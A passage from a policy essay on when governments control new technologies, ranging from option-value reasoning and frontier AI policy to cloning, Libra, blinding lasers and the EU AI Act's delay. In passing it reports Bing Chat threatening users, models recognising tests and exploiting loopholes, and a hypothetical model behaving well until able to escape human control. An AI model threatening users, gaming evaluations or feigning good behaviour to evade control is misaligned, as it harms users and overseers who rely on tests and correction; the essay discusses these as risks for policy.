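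Collingridge also proposed ways around this dilemma. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI also has heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, and nobody can remove a power station that quickly, so AI is probably entrenched more by its users and investors than by its machinery.

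Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but stronger in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists can predict a new engine's exhaust because it still burns fuel. In such cases governments usually act late but catch up. They were slower, and argued more, when scientists had only just discovered how the harm occurred, as with smog in the 1950s and ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1970s. The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does, which is fairly good evidence that uncertainty holds governments back.

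Uncertainty can also be an excuse for waiting. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and the article attributes most of the supposed scientific controversy since then to people with an interest in preventing controls. One way to tell an excuse from a good reason is to look at what a government does once it has the evidence. The US House of Representatives had a good reason to wait for research on exploding boilers, but much less reason to keep waiting, as it did, after it got the results.

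### The value of keeping options open

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what a decision-maker gains by not committing too early. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model in its simplest form. In it, a planner must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land now or leave it wild until a second period. At the start of that period, he learns how much the land is worth wild and how much it is worth developed. He can then choose the better option only if he has left the land wild, because development is permanent.

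The land will later be worth W if it stays wild and D if he develops it. If he leaves it alone for now and chooses after learning W and D, he can expect E[max(W, D)], the average of the higher value in each case. If he had to choose before learning them, he could expect only max(E[W], E[D]), the higher of the two averages. The difference is the option value of leaving the land wild. It is never negative, because after hearing the news he can still make the choice he would have made without it. It is zero if no possible news would change his mind. A planner who ignores option value will develop too much land too soon.

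The option value argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, so uncertainty does not always favour caution about a new technology. Fisher showed that the same mathematics describes a firm that gains by waiting to build a factory. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent can be irreversible. If a safety rule makes companies buy equipment they cannot resell, or drives engineers abroad for good, option value is a reason to delay the rule.

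Decisions about AI differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them. A government that delays such a release by six months can still allow it later, though the company may have lost customers to a rival. Large new agencies and spending programmes are harder to reverse than a delay, as American counterterrorism spending was after 2001.

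### A worked example

Suppose officials planning for two periods think there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous. A dangerous technology has a 30 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 in each period without control, though the loss can happen only once. A harmless one never causes it. Control prevents the loss and costs 4 per period.

If they looked only at the first period, they would not choose control, because it costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of only 3 (10 percent of 30 percent of 100).

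Now suppose everyone will know after the first period whether the technology is dangerous. If the officials act now, they pay 4, and there is a 10 percent chance that they will have to pay another 4 in the second period, which makes 4.4. If they wait, they accept the expected loss of 3 and face the same 10 percent chance of paying 4 later, which makes 3.4. Waiting is cheaper. (This assumes that they control a dangerous technology in the second period even if the loss has already happened. If they saved their money in that case, waiting would cost 3.28.)

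Entrenchment can make acting early the better choice. Suppose officials who do not act in the first period cannot act in the second. A dangerous technology left alone for both periods has a 51 percent chance of causing the loss, so the expected cost of waiting is 5.1. The expected cost of acting is still 4.4, because officials can lift the control if the technology turns out to be harmless. Acting now has the lower expected cost because of its option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose again after learning whether the technology is dangerous. With that knowledge, the expected cost in the second period is 0.4. Without it, officials' best choice would be to lift the control and accept an expected loss of 3. The option value is therefore 2.6.

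Control may also prevent learning, since people find out little about a technology that nobody is allowed to use. Suppose that officials who act now learn nothing and have to keep the control for both periods. Acting now then costs 8 and waiting costs 5.1, so waiting is again the better choice, even though officials will have no second chance.

With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, acting is cheaper in every case.

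| What officials expect | Loss of 100: act now | Loss of 100: wait | Loss of 1,000: act now | Loss of 1,000: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They will learn the truth and can still act later | 4.4 | **3.4** | **4.4** | 30.4 |
| They will learn the truth but cannot act later unless they act now | **4.4** | 5.1 | **4.4** | 51 |
| Control prevents learning, and they cannot act later unless they act now | 8 | **5.1** | **8** | 51 |

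The choice therefore depends on what officials would learn by waiting that they could not learn under control, whether they could still act later, and how large the loss could be. Learning and entrenchment change the answer only if the loss is between about 86 and 157. Below that range, waiting is better in every row of the table, and above it, acting is. With the loss fixed at 100, they change the answer only if the chance that the technology is dangerous is between about 8.5 and 16 percent. Estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by much more than that, so many people who seem to disagree about whether to wait for evidence probably disagree about how likely and how bad the harm is.

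### The demand for evidence

Several prominent people have argued that governments should not restrict AI without stronger evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's frontier AI bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took the milder position that only policies that commit a government heavily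 should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

There is a good case for this view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly the technology changed after the veto. Developers got large improvements by giving models more computing time to answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that a given level of performance was possible with less computing power than before. The California bill's threshold, which relied on training costs, might soon have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. Legislators could have amended the threshold, but laws are slow to change.

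Casper and colleagues reply that a government that insists on evidence before making any rules may never get it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. For example, Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and the assistant sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court may later make them hand over the documents. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also tend to neglect harms that are much harder to measure than others.

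They therefore distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports on serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a model down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

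Officials who demand evidence but do nothing to produce it run the risks of waiting and get little of the benefit. The worked example assumed that the truth would come out after one period, but time alone may reveal very little. If the first period passes without a loss, officials should lower their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. They would still not find control worth its cost in the second period, so waiting would cost them 5.1 in total. If a reporting rule revealed the truth while they could still act on it, waiting would cost 3.4, so the rule would be worth adopting at any cost up to 1.7.

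Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden of process rules a little too readily. An independent assessor needs access to a company's secrets, and somebody in government has to understand the reports. But they are right that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, so a legal duty would add less work than it might seem.

They also accuse some of their opponents of conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies, including Meta, that their article did not list, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation by calling for more research. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. Several of the 17, including Bommasani, later worked on the California report. It recommended transparency requirements, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm, all of which would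 produce evidence. The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and their remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules.

### Predicting a harm that has never happened

Some people who ask for evidence mean evidence of harm that has already occurred. Bommasani and colleagues reject this standard in the California report, writing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, uses the example of Mount St. Helens in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). Geologists were fairly confident that the volcano would soon erupt, although it had been quiet for more than a century.

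The examples show that people can predict a disaster without having seen one like it. But physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission, and geologists had studied other volcanoes and could measure the earthquakes under this one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a much more capable AI model would do. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on experiments with weaker models and on general arguments, so they deserve to be taken seriously, but with less confidence than a geologist's warning.

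The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. The 2025 edition also warned that a sudden leap in capability could leave no time to prevent the harm. The 2026 report drew on more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries, and makes no policy recommendations.

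Their findings suggest that governments will learn more about some dangers than others by waiting. Companies and security analysts have documented criminals using AI for fraud and cyberattacks, so evidence about these harms will probably keep improving. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, is harder to study. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet do this. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If that continues, tests may become less informative as their results become more important.

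AI developers have sometimes taken precautions without conclusive evidence of danger. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. The safeguards were a small enough burden to be worth adding even if the danger was not real.

### Commitments that depend on a capability

A developer or a government can also decide in advance what it will do if a danger appears. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a certain precaution if tests show that a model has a certain capability. The developer doesn't need to take the precaution while models are weak, and it doesn't have to start the argument from scratch when they become strong. Looking back on swine flu, Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have set a trigger for vaccination, which would have worked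 in a similar way.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several contain such commitments. Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bommasani and colleagues report that in February 2025 the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. Google set an early-warning threshold below the level of cyberattack capability that it considered critical. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed this threshold, which gave the company some time to prepare.

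In the worked example, a reliable commitment makes later control possible and so removes the main argument for acting now, but this depends on the test. Suppose officials can still act in the second period, but their test detects only half of all dangerous technologies. Waiting then costs 4.25, compared with 5.1 without a test and 3.4 with a perfect one. The test also has to come before the danger. If the loss is 1,000, the expected loss in the first period alone is 30, and a test at the end of that period cannot reduce it. Companies usually test a model before they release it, which helps, but a model could also do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

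The other weakness is that most of these commitments are voluntary. The same company typically chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, under pressure from competitors who may be about to release their own models. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A government could write a similar trigger into law, but it would still need tests it could trust.

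### When nobody survives to learn

Societies have learned to control many technologies by correcting the causes of accidents. Americans learned this way from steamboat explosions, which killed many people, but the country survived each one. The method fails if the first serious accident destroys the society. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that late control of pollution counts as a success only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

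A good record is not very reassuring in such cases. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those flights had made engineers less attentive to warnings. NASA could at least investigate and redesign the shuttle. Nobody could investigate an accident that killed everyone, and however high the risk was, anyone alive to check the record will find no such accident. Some scientists feared that certain research on modified organisms and particle collisions might cause a global catastrophe. Nothing went wrong in the experiments that went ahead, but according to the law review article, this could mean either that the experts assessed the risks well or that humanity was lucky.

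Small accidents can sometimes teach people what they would otherwise learn only from a fatal one. Nuclear engineers and airlines learn a great deal from minor failures, because many of the faults that cause them can also cause major ones. AI developers can likewise learn from misbehaving models, if weak models fail in the same ways strong ones would. A model that behaved well until it was capable enough to escape human control would produce no small accidents to learn from.

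The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. In the last row of the table, a loss of 1,000 makes control worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1.6 percent. With a loss of 1 million, a chance of about 1 in 60,000 is enough. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero, and anyone who wants a technology banned can imagine a larger loss. Control may also cause very large losses, such as medicines that nobody discovers. It therefore makes sense to ask for a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen, backed by some experimental evidence, before accepting large losses to prevent it. Even with such an account, a government may decide to wait because it thinks the danger is too unlikely or control too damaging, but it cannot count on learning from the first accident whether it was right.

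## Contrary view: states do act before harm, and some of those controls last

All five explanations depend on the claim that states usually wait for a crisis. That pattern may be partly an illusion, because when a good rule prevents a boiler explosion, historians have no explosion to write about. The famous cases are therefore mostly ones in which control came late.

Suppose a country faces 100 dangerous technologies. It controls 40 of them early, and none of these ever does serious harm. Of the other 60, 20 cause disasters, and the country controls those 20 only afterward. Early control is then twice as common as late control. But if people remember all 20 disasters and only five of the 40 early controls, four out of five of the controls they remember came after a disaster.

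These numbers are invented, and nobody has the complete list needed to calculate real ones. No harm follows when a control works or when the danger was never real, so cases without harm can show that governments sometimes act early, but not that they were right to. A few cases in which the government clearly acted first can still help show what made that possible.

### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Nobody had cloned a person. The team had needed 277 attempts to produce one healthy lamb, so trying the method on people would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick babies. But most of the objections to human cloning were moral.

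On February 24 President Bill Clinton asked an advisory commission on bioethics to report on cloning within 90 days. On March 4, before the commission had reported, he barred all federal agencies from spending money on cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily.

The order required the government to give up almost nothing. Clinton admitted that it was not funding any such work and said, according to the Associated Press, that he "just wanted to make sure that we keep it that way". Federal rules already restricted research on human embryos, although Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, noted that they did not cover every agency or explicitly mention embryos meant for implantation. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* reported that Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the president wanted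 to reassure the public and give the commission time to think. NIH posted the order, the White House's *Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), on its website again in 2021, which suggests that the order lasted.

Only Congress could clearly bind private laboratories, and it never did. Hardly any member defended cloning babies, but some also wanted to outlaw cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect that research. In February 1998 a ban on both won 42 votes in the Senate, 18 short of the 60 needed to end debate. The House passed such bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The Food and Drug Administration claimed in 1998 that it already had authority over attempts to clone a person, but Congress did not confirm this.

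Britain did pass a law against reproductive cloning. Since 1990 it had required a licence for work on human embryos, and the government assumed that the licensing authority could prevent reproductive cloning by refusing one. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 law did not cover embryos created by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (TSO, 2001) explains that this left the authority unable to enforce a ban. On December 4, less than three weeks after the ruling, a new law made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman's womb. In 2008 Parliament replaced that law with a broader rule, under which doctors may generally implant only embryos that come from an egg and sperm and have unaltered DNA.

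British legislators were probably no more worried about cloning than American ones. But Parliament had settled the argument over embryo research earlier in 2001 by allowing it under licence, so legislators could vote on a short bill that dealt only with reproductive cloning, which almost everybody opposed.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about experiments that would put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk.

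Biologists could ignore the letter and the Asilomar agreement without punishment, so neither was state control. NIH issued binding guidelines on June 23, 1976, for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. Some experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for research they supported, and most companies chose to follow them, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

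The scientists had hoped that Asilomar would calm people. Time's *Doomsday* reports that it produced frightening headlines instead, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some of their riskier work while a citizens' board studied it. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

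A national law seemed likely to follow. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed. Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter standards than the federal ones, while the main House bill would have overridden local rules. Universities lobbied hard. One House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978.

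By 1977 several of the scientists who first raised the alarm thought they had greatly overstated the danger, and that June 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. This account comes from *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in Reason, a libertarian magazine that plainly shared their opinion. But biologists have since done an enormous amount of this work without the epidemics that people feared, which supports the scientists' view.

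NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months for several years. Loosening them took a long struggle, but Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, needed no new statute to do it. If Kennedy's bill had passed in 1977, Congress might have had to vote again to remove rules against a danger that scientists no longer believed in.

### Facebook's Libra

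In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that its more than two billion users could send one another. A basket of national currencies would back it, and an association in Geneva would run it. Officials feared that it would help criminals launder money, that a rush to cash it in could spread panic to banks, and that a private company would weaken governments' control over money.

Governments reacted within weeks of Facebook announcing Libra, its planned digital currency. Some members of Congress demanded a halt, and committees questioned the project's leader, David Marcus, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In September France and Germany opposed Libra's launch in Europe. In October two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining the project could bring closer scrutiny of their other business, and all three left within days.

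The association scaled back its plan to coins each tied to a single national currency and renamed the project Diem. It had first applied for approval in Switzerland but moved to the United States in 2021, as Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology* describes. Diem never launched, and on January 31, 2022, its owners announced the sale of its technology to Silvergate, a California bank, for $182 million, according to DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*. Diem's chief executive wrote in *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* that federal regulators had praised the design but made clear that "the project could not move ahead".

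Levey's account is plausible, although he had an obvious reason to blame regulators rather than the project's lost partners. No regulator appears to have issued a formal stop order, and none needed to, because Diem planned to issue its coins through a bank, and banks rarely start a controversial business against their supervisors' wishes. A company also has little to challenge in court when officials only withhold their support.

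Regulators stopped Diem, the most famous project, before it could do any harm, but the control covered only that one company's product. Tether, another stablecoin (a digital coin meant to keep a steady value), grew from less than $5 billion in June 2019 to nearly $80 billion when Diem was sold. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a much less famous stablecoin, collapsed along with its sister currency, and their holders lost about $40 billion. Congress did not create a national licensing system for stablecoins until July 2025.

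### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, when they were still mostly an idea. By 1995 the American military was developing laser weapons, and the Chinese arms company Norinco was advertising a laser that could injure soldiers' eyes. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* describes signs that such weapons were about to spread. Human Rights Watch warned that guerrillas and terrorists might soon have them. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and the United States, which had resisted restrictions for years, changed its position shortly before the final negotiations.

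On October 13, 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The protocol bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids governments to transfer them to anyone. According to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Red Cross said this was only the second time states had banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle, after exploding bullets in 1868.

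The ban is narrow. It does not mention building or storing such weapons, it allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and an army does not break it if a laser rangefinder happens to blind someone. It took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. As far as is publicly known, states have largely complied with it.

The conference's other main task was to strengthen the rules on landmines, which were killing or maiming thousands of civilians a year. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recorded that the delegates went home without an agreement on mines. Yet in the same few weeks, the same governments agreed to control blinding lasers, which had not yet hurt anyone in battle. Armies owned millions of mines and had defence plans that relied on them, but hardly any had a blinding laser. This is a good reason to think that how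 entrenched a weapon is can matter more than how much harm it has done.

### Why these governments could act early

| Case | What drew attention | Power the state already had | Strength of the industry | Clarity of the harm | Control that resulted | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning, United States | Dolly, a capability jump | Federal spending | Weak on cloning babies, stronger on embryo research | Medical risks fairly clear, but the main objection was moral | Funding ban, with no national law for private laboratories | Apparently yes |
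| Human cloning, Britain | Dolly, then a court ruling | Licensing of embryo work, with a gap | Weak on cloning babies | As above | Criminal ban | Yes, in a broader form since 2008 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warnings | Conditions on research grants | Few companies, but influential universities | Very uncertain | Safety rules for funded laboratories, and some local laws | Yes, but much weaker |
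| Libra | An announcement by a famous company | Bank supervision | Strong, but many partners left | Plausible but untested | Approval withheld | Until the project ended; licensed stablecoins are now legal |
| Blinding lasers | A long campaign, then signs of spread | Choice of their own weapons, and an existing treaty | Weak | Very clear | Ban on use and transfer | Yes |

The cases weaken the strong version of the attention view, in which only a disaster can put a danger on the agenda. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, put human cloning on the agenda in 1997. Attention still mattered, since each danger was easy to picture or involved a famous company. Sweden's proposal waited 22 years, until the weapons were close to the market.

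These cases give more support to the explanation about legal power. Clinton acted within days on federal spending, which he controlled, while private laboratories stayed largely outside national law. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and bank supervisors could discourage a bank. But the British case contradicts the idea that a legislature will fill a gap in the law only after a crisis. Parliament needed a court ruling and a problem everyone could understand.

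The industry-resistance explanation fits cloning and blinding lasers well, because few companies expected to make money from either. It also fits recombinant DNA, if universities count as the industry. They accepted rules from NIH, which paid for their research, but fought a statute. Libra is an exception, because Facebook, one of the world's richest companies, lost. Zuckerberg was unpopular after years of privacy scandals, and his partners had more to fear from regulators than to gain from the project. Nobody had yet put savings into Libra, so stopping it took nothing away from voters.

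That also meant officials risked little blame. An unnecessary ban on cloning babies would have inconvenienced almost nobody, and few voters would have missed a currency they had never used. Recombinant DNA is a better test of whether officials are blamed for excessive caution, because many scientists later thought the fears had been exaggerated. Fredrickson did not suffer as David Sencer did after swine flu, probably because the guidelines had delayed experiments rather than injured people.

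The explanation from uncertainty fits these cases worst, at least in its simple form. Governments acted on blinding lasers when the harm was very clear, but they also acted on recombinant DNA when hardly anyone could estimate the danger. NIH did so fairly safely because it could relax its rules as scientists learned more, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

When governments restricted Libra and cloning, they were also protecting something they already cared about. Libra threatened their control of money, and cloning offended many voters' moral beliefs. China's early rules on chatbots similarly protected the state's control of public information. Governments may be quicker to act on a forecast of harm to their own authority, or to a value people already hold, than on a forecast of an unfamiliar kind of accident.

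The contrary view is therefore right that states do act early, probably more often than people remember. It is less convincing if it implies that governments could easily have done the same for steamboats or frontier AI, which already had investors and many users by the time governments seriously considered controlling them.

### Higgs's ratchet and the chemical plants

An early control also has to last after people forget why they wanted it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that powers taken in a crisis tend to stay. He found what he called a ratchet effect, in which the US government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank somewhat afterwards, but remained larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth.

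Several things keep the ratchet from slipping back. In the Mercatus Center's later *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs describes how people inside and outside government use a crisis to create agencies, statutes and court decisions that serve their purposes. He also thought people come to regard the larger government as normal. Even an abolished agency can return. According to the Independent Institute's *Coronacrisis and Leviathan*, the War Finance Corporation of the First World War came back in the Depression as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation.

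If Higgs is right, controls imposed after a crisis are both easier to obtain and more likely to last than controls imposed before one. But he was mainly explaining the growth of government as a whole, and a government can keep growing while it loses particular powers. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, an American security program, are a good example of such a loss.

Congress authorized the program in 2006 in response to a crisis, the attacks of September 2001, but before terrorists had attacked an American chemical plant on anything like that scale. Officials screened more than 40,000 sites and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. The high-risk sites had to adopt security plans, accept inspections and have staff with access to dangerous chemicals checked against a list of suspected terrorists.

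The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the House had passed a renewal, but the Senate left for its summer break without acting. Senator Rand Paul had objected to passing the bill quickly by unanimous consent. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the program was still lapsed in November 2026, largely because of that objection.

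The agency in charge can now only offer voluntary advice. Before the lapse, it inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them. It also checked about 300 new names a day, and it estimated that some 41,000 people gained access to dangerous chemicals without a check in the first months after the lapse. These figures come from HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, which someone at the agency wrote to argue for restoring the program. They describe lost precautions and do not show how much more likely an attack has become.

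Chemical manufacturers asked Congress to renew the program, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, so industry resistance cannot explain the lapse. One objection could stop the quick procedure, but Senate leaders could still have scheduled debate and a vote. Presumably they thought other business mattered more. Few voters had heard of the program, and the danger had not materialized in two decades, so it gave senators no deadline.

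The program was also vulnerable because Congress had only ever authorized it for a few years at a time. If Congress had a 90 percent chance of renewing a program every two years, the program would have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting 20 years without a gap. To end a permanent program, an opponent has to get a repeal through both houses, and a single senator can slow that down too. The obstacles that make early controls hard to pass therefore also protect them afterwards, as long as the controls have no expiry date.

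The lapse counts against a simple reading of Higgs, because the power grew out of the worst terrorist attack in American history and still did not last. But it fits his larger point fairly well. Much of the counterterrorism spending from the same period survived, and it employed far more people who could defend it. How many people depend on a control may matter more to its survival than whether it began with a crisis.

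### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most important early control on AI so far. It became law in August 2024 without any AI catastrophe to prompt it, and it has no expiry date. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

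Those duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers who refuse. This power comes close to the stop order that the US government lacks, but it applies only to the European market, so a company could comply by withholding the model from Europe and still offer it elsewhere.

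The high-risk rules were due to take effect on the same day, but legislators postponed them less than a week before. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that the rules were postponed because the technical standards companies needed were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

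TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, as saying that this was "not about backing down from the rules". It also mentions reports that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the Act and that the US government had raised concerns. A campaigner at Finance Watch, a consumer-minded pressure group, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission was following a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy to the detriment of consumers. By contrast, Raposo (2026) complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act is too demanding of companies and that legislators gave themselves more time instead of fixing it.

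The official reason is probably genuine, because it is expensive to comply with a rule before anyone has settled what compliance requires. But the EU set its own timetable and had two years to prepare. If a biased or faulty system had caused a well-known disaster in that time, governments would surely have found it harder to justify the unfinished standard to the victims.

The delay will also have some permanent effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities are treated differently. A program that sorts job applications for private employers and goes on sale in October 2027 could therefore escape the rules for years, even though it would have been covered from the start under the original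 dates.

The amending law nevertheless left the duties on general-purpose models in place and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to inspect companies and demand information, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. It also added a ban, effective from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. Such systems were already in wide use and hurting people, whereas the rules that legislators postponed addressed harms that were mostly still forecasts.

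This fits the idea that early controls can survive without a disaster but are the easiest to postpone. The high-risk rules would have imposed costs on thousands of companies at once, while only a small number of developers build the most capable general-purpose models. Keeping the powers over those developers has also been fairly easy politically. The powers would be much harder to defend if the Commission forced a company to withdraw a popular model that had not yet hurt anyone.

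## Do accidents and near misses bring control?

A disaster may cause the law that follows it, as people usually assume, or it may only set the date for a law that was about to pass anyway. Some disasters lead to no law at all. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars now widely accept that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They study the American drug law of 1938, which followed the "elixir" poisonings of 1937.

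### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical found in antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety. It sent out 633 shipments in September. Medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent could destroy the kidneys (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

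The 1937 elixir tragedy was both a disaster and a near miss for a much larger one. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it, and with help from state and local officials they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. Less than six gallons had killed 105 people. If patients had taken the rest with the same results, about 4,300 would have died. The FDA could seize the recovered gallons only because the label misleadingly called the medicine an "elixir".

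A bill to replace the old drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, six months before the first shipments. Ballentine writes that legislators had resolved most of their disagreements by then, but the bill had stalled. One remaining dispute was whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police drug advertising, and in March 1938 Congress gave the job to the FTC in a separate law. The House passed the drug bill on June 1, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 25, about eight months after the deaths became known.

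Earlier injuries had not been enough to move the bill forward. An eyelash dye had blinded some women, a tonic containing radium had killed people slowly, and the FDA had displayed such products to show what the old law allowed. The number of victims does not explain why the elixir had more effect. Wilcox (2008), in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, asks why there was so little outrage in 1930, when a poisoned patent medicine paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. Most of them were poor men who drank the medicine for its alcohol during Prohibition. By contrast, many of the elixir's victims had taken it on a doctor's advice, and about a third were children. But Congress also had no drug bill before it in 1930, so it is hard to tell whether sympathy for the victims or a ready proposal mattered more.

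### How officials explained the deaths

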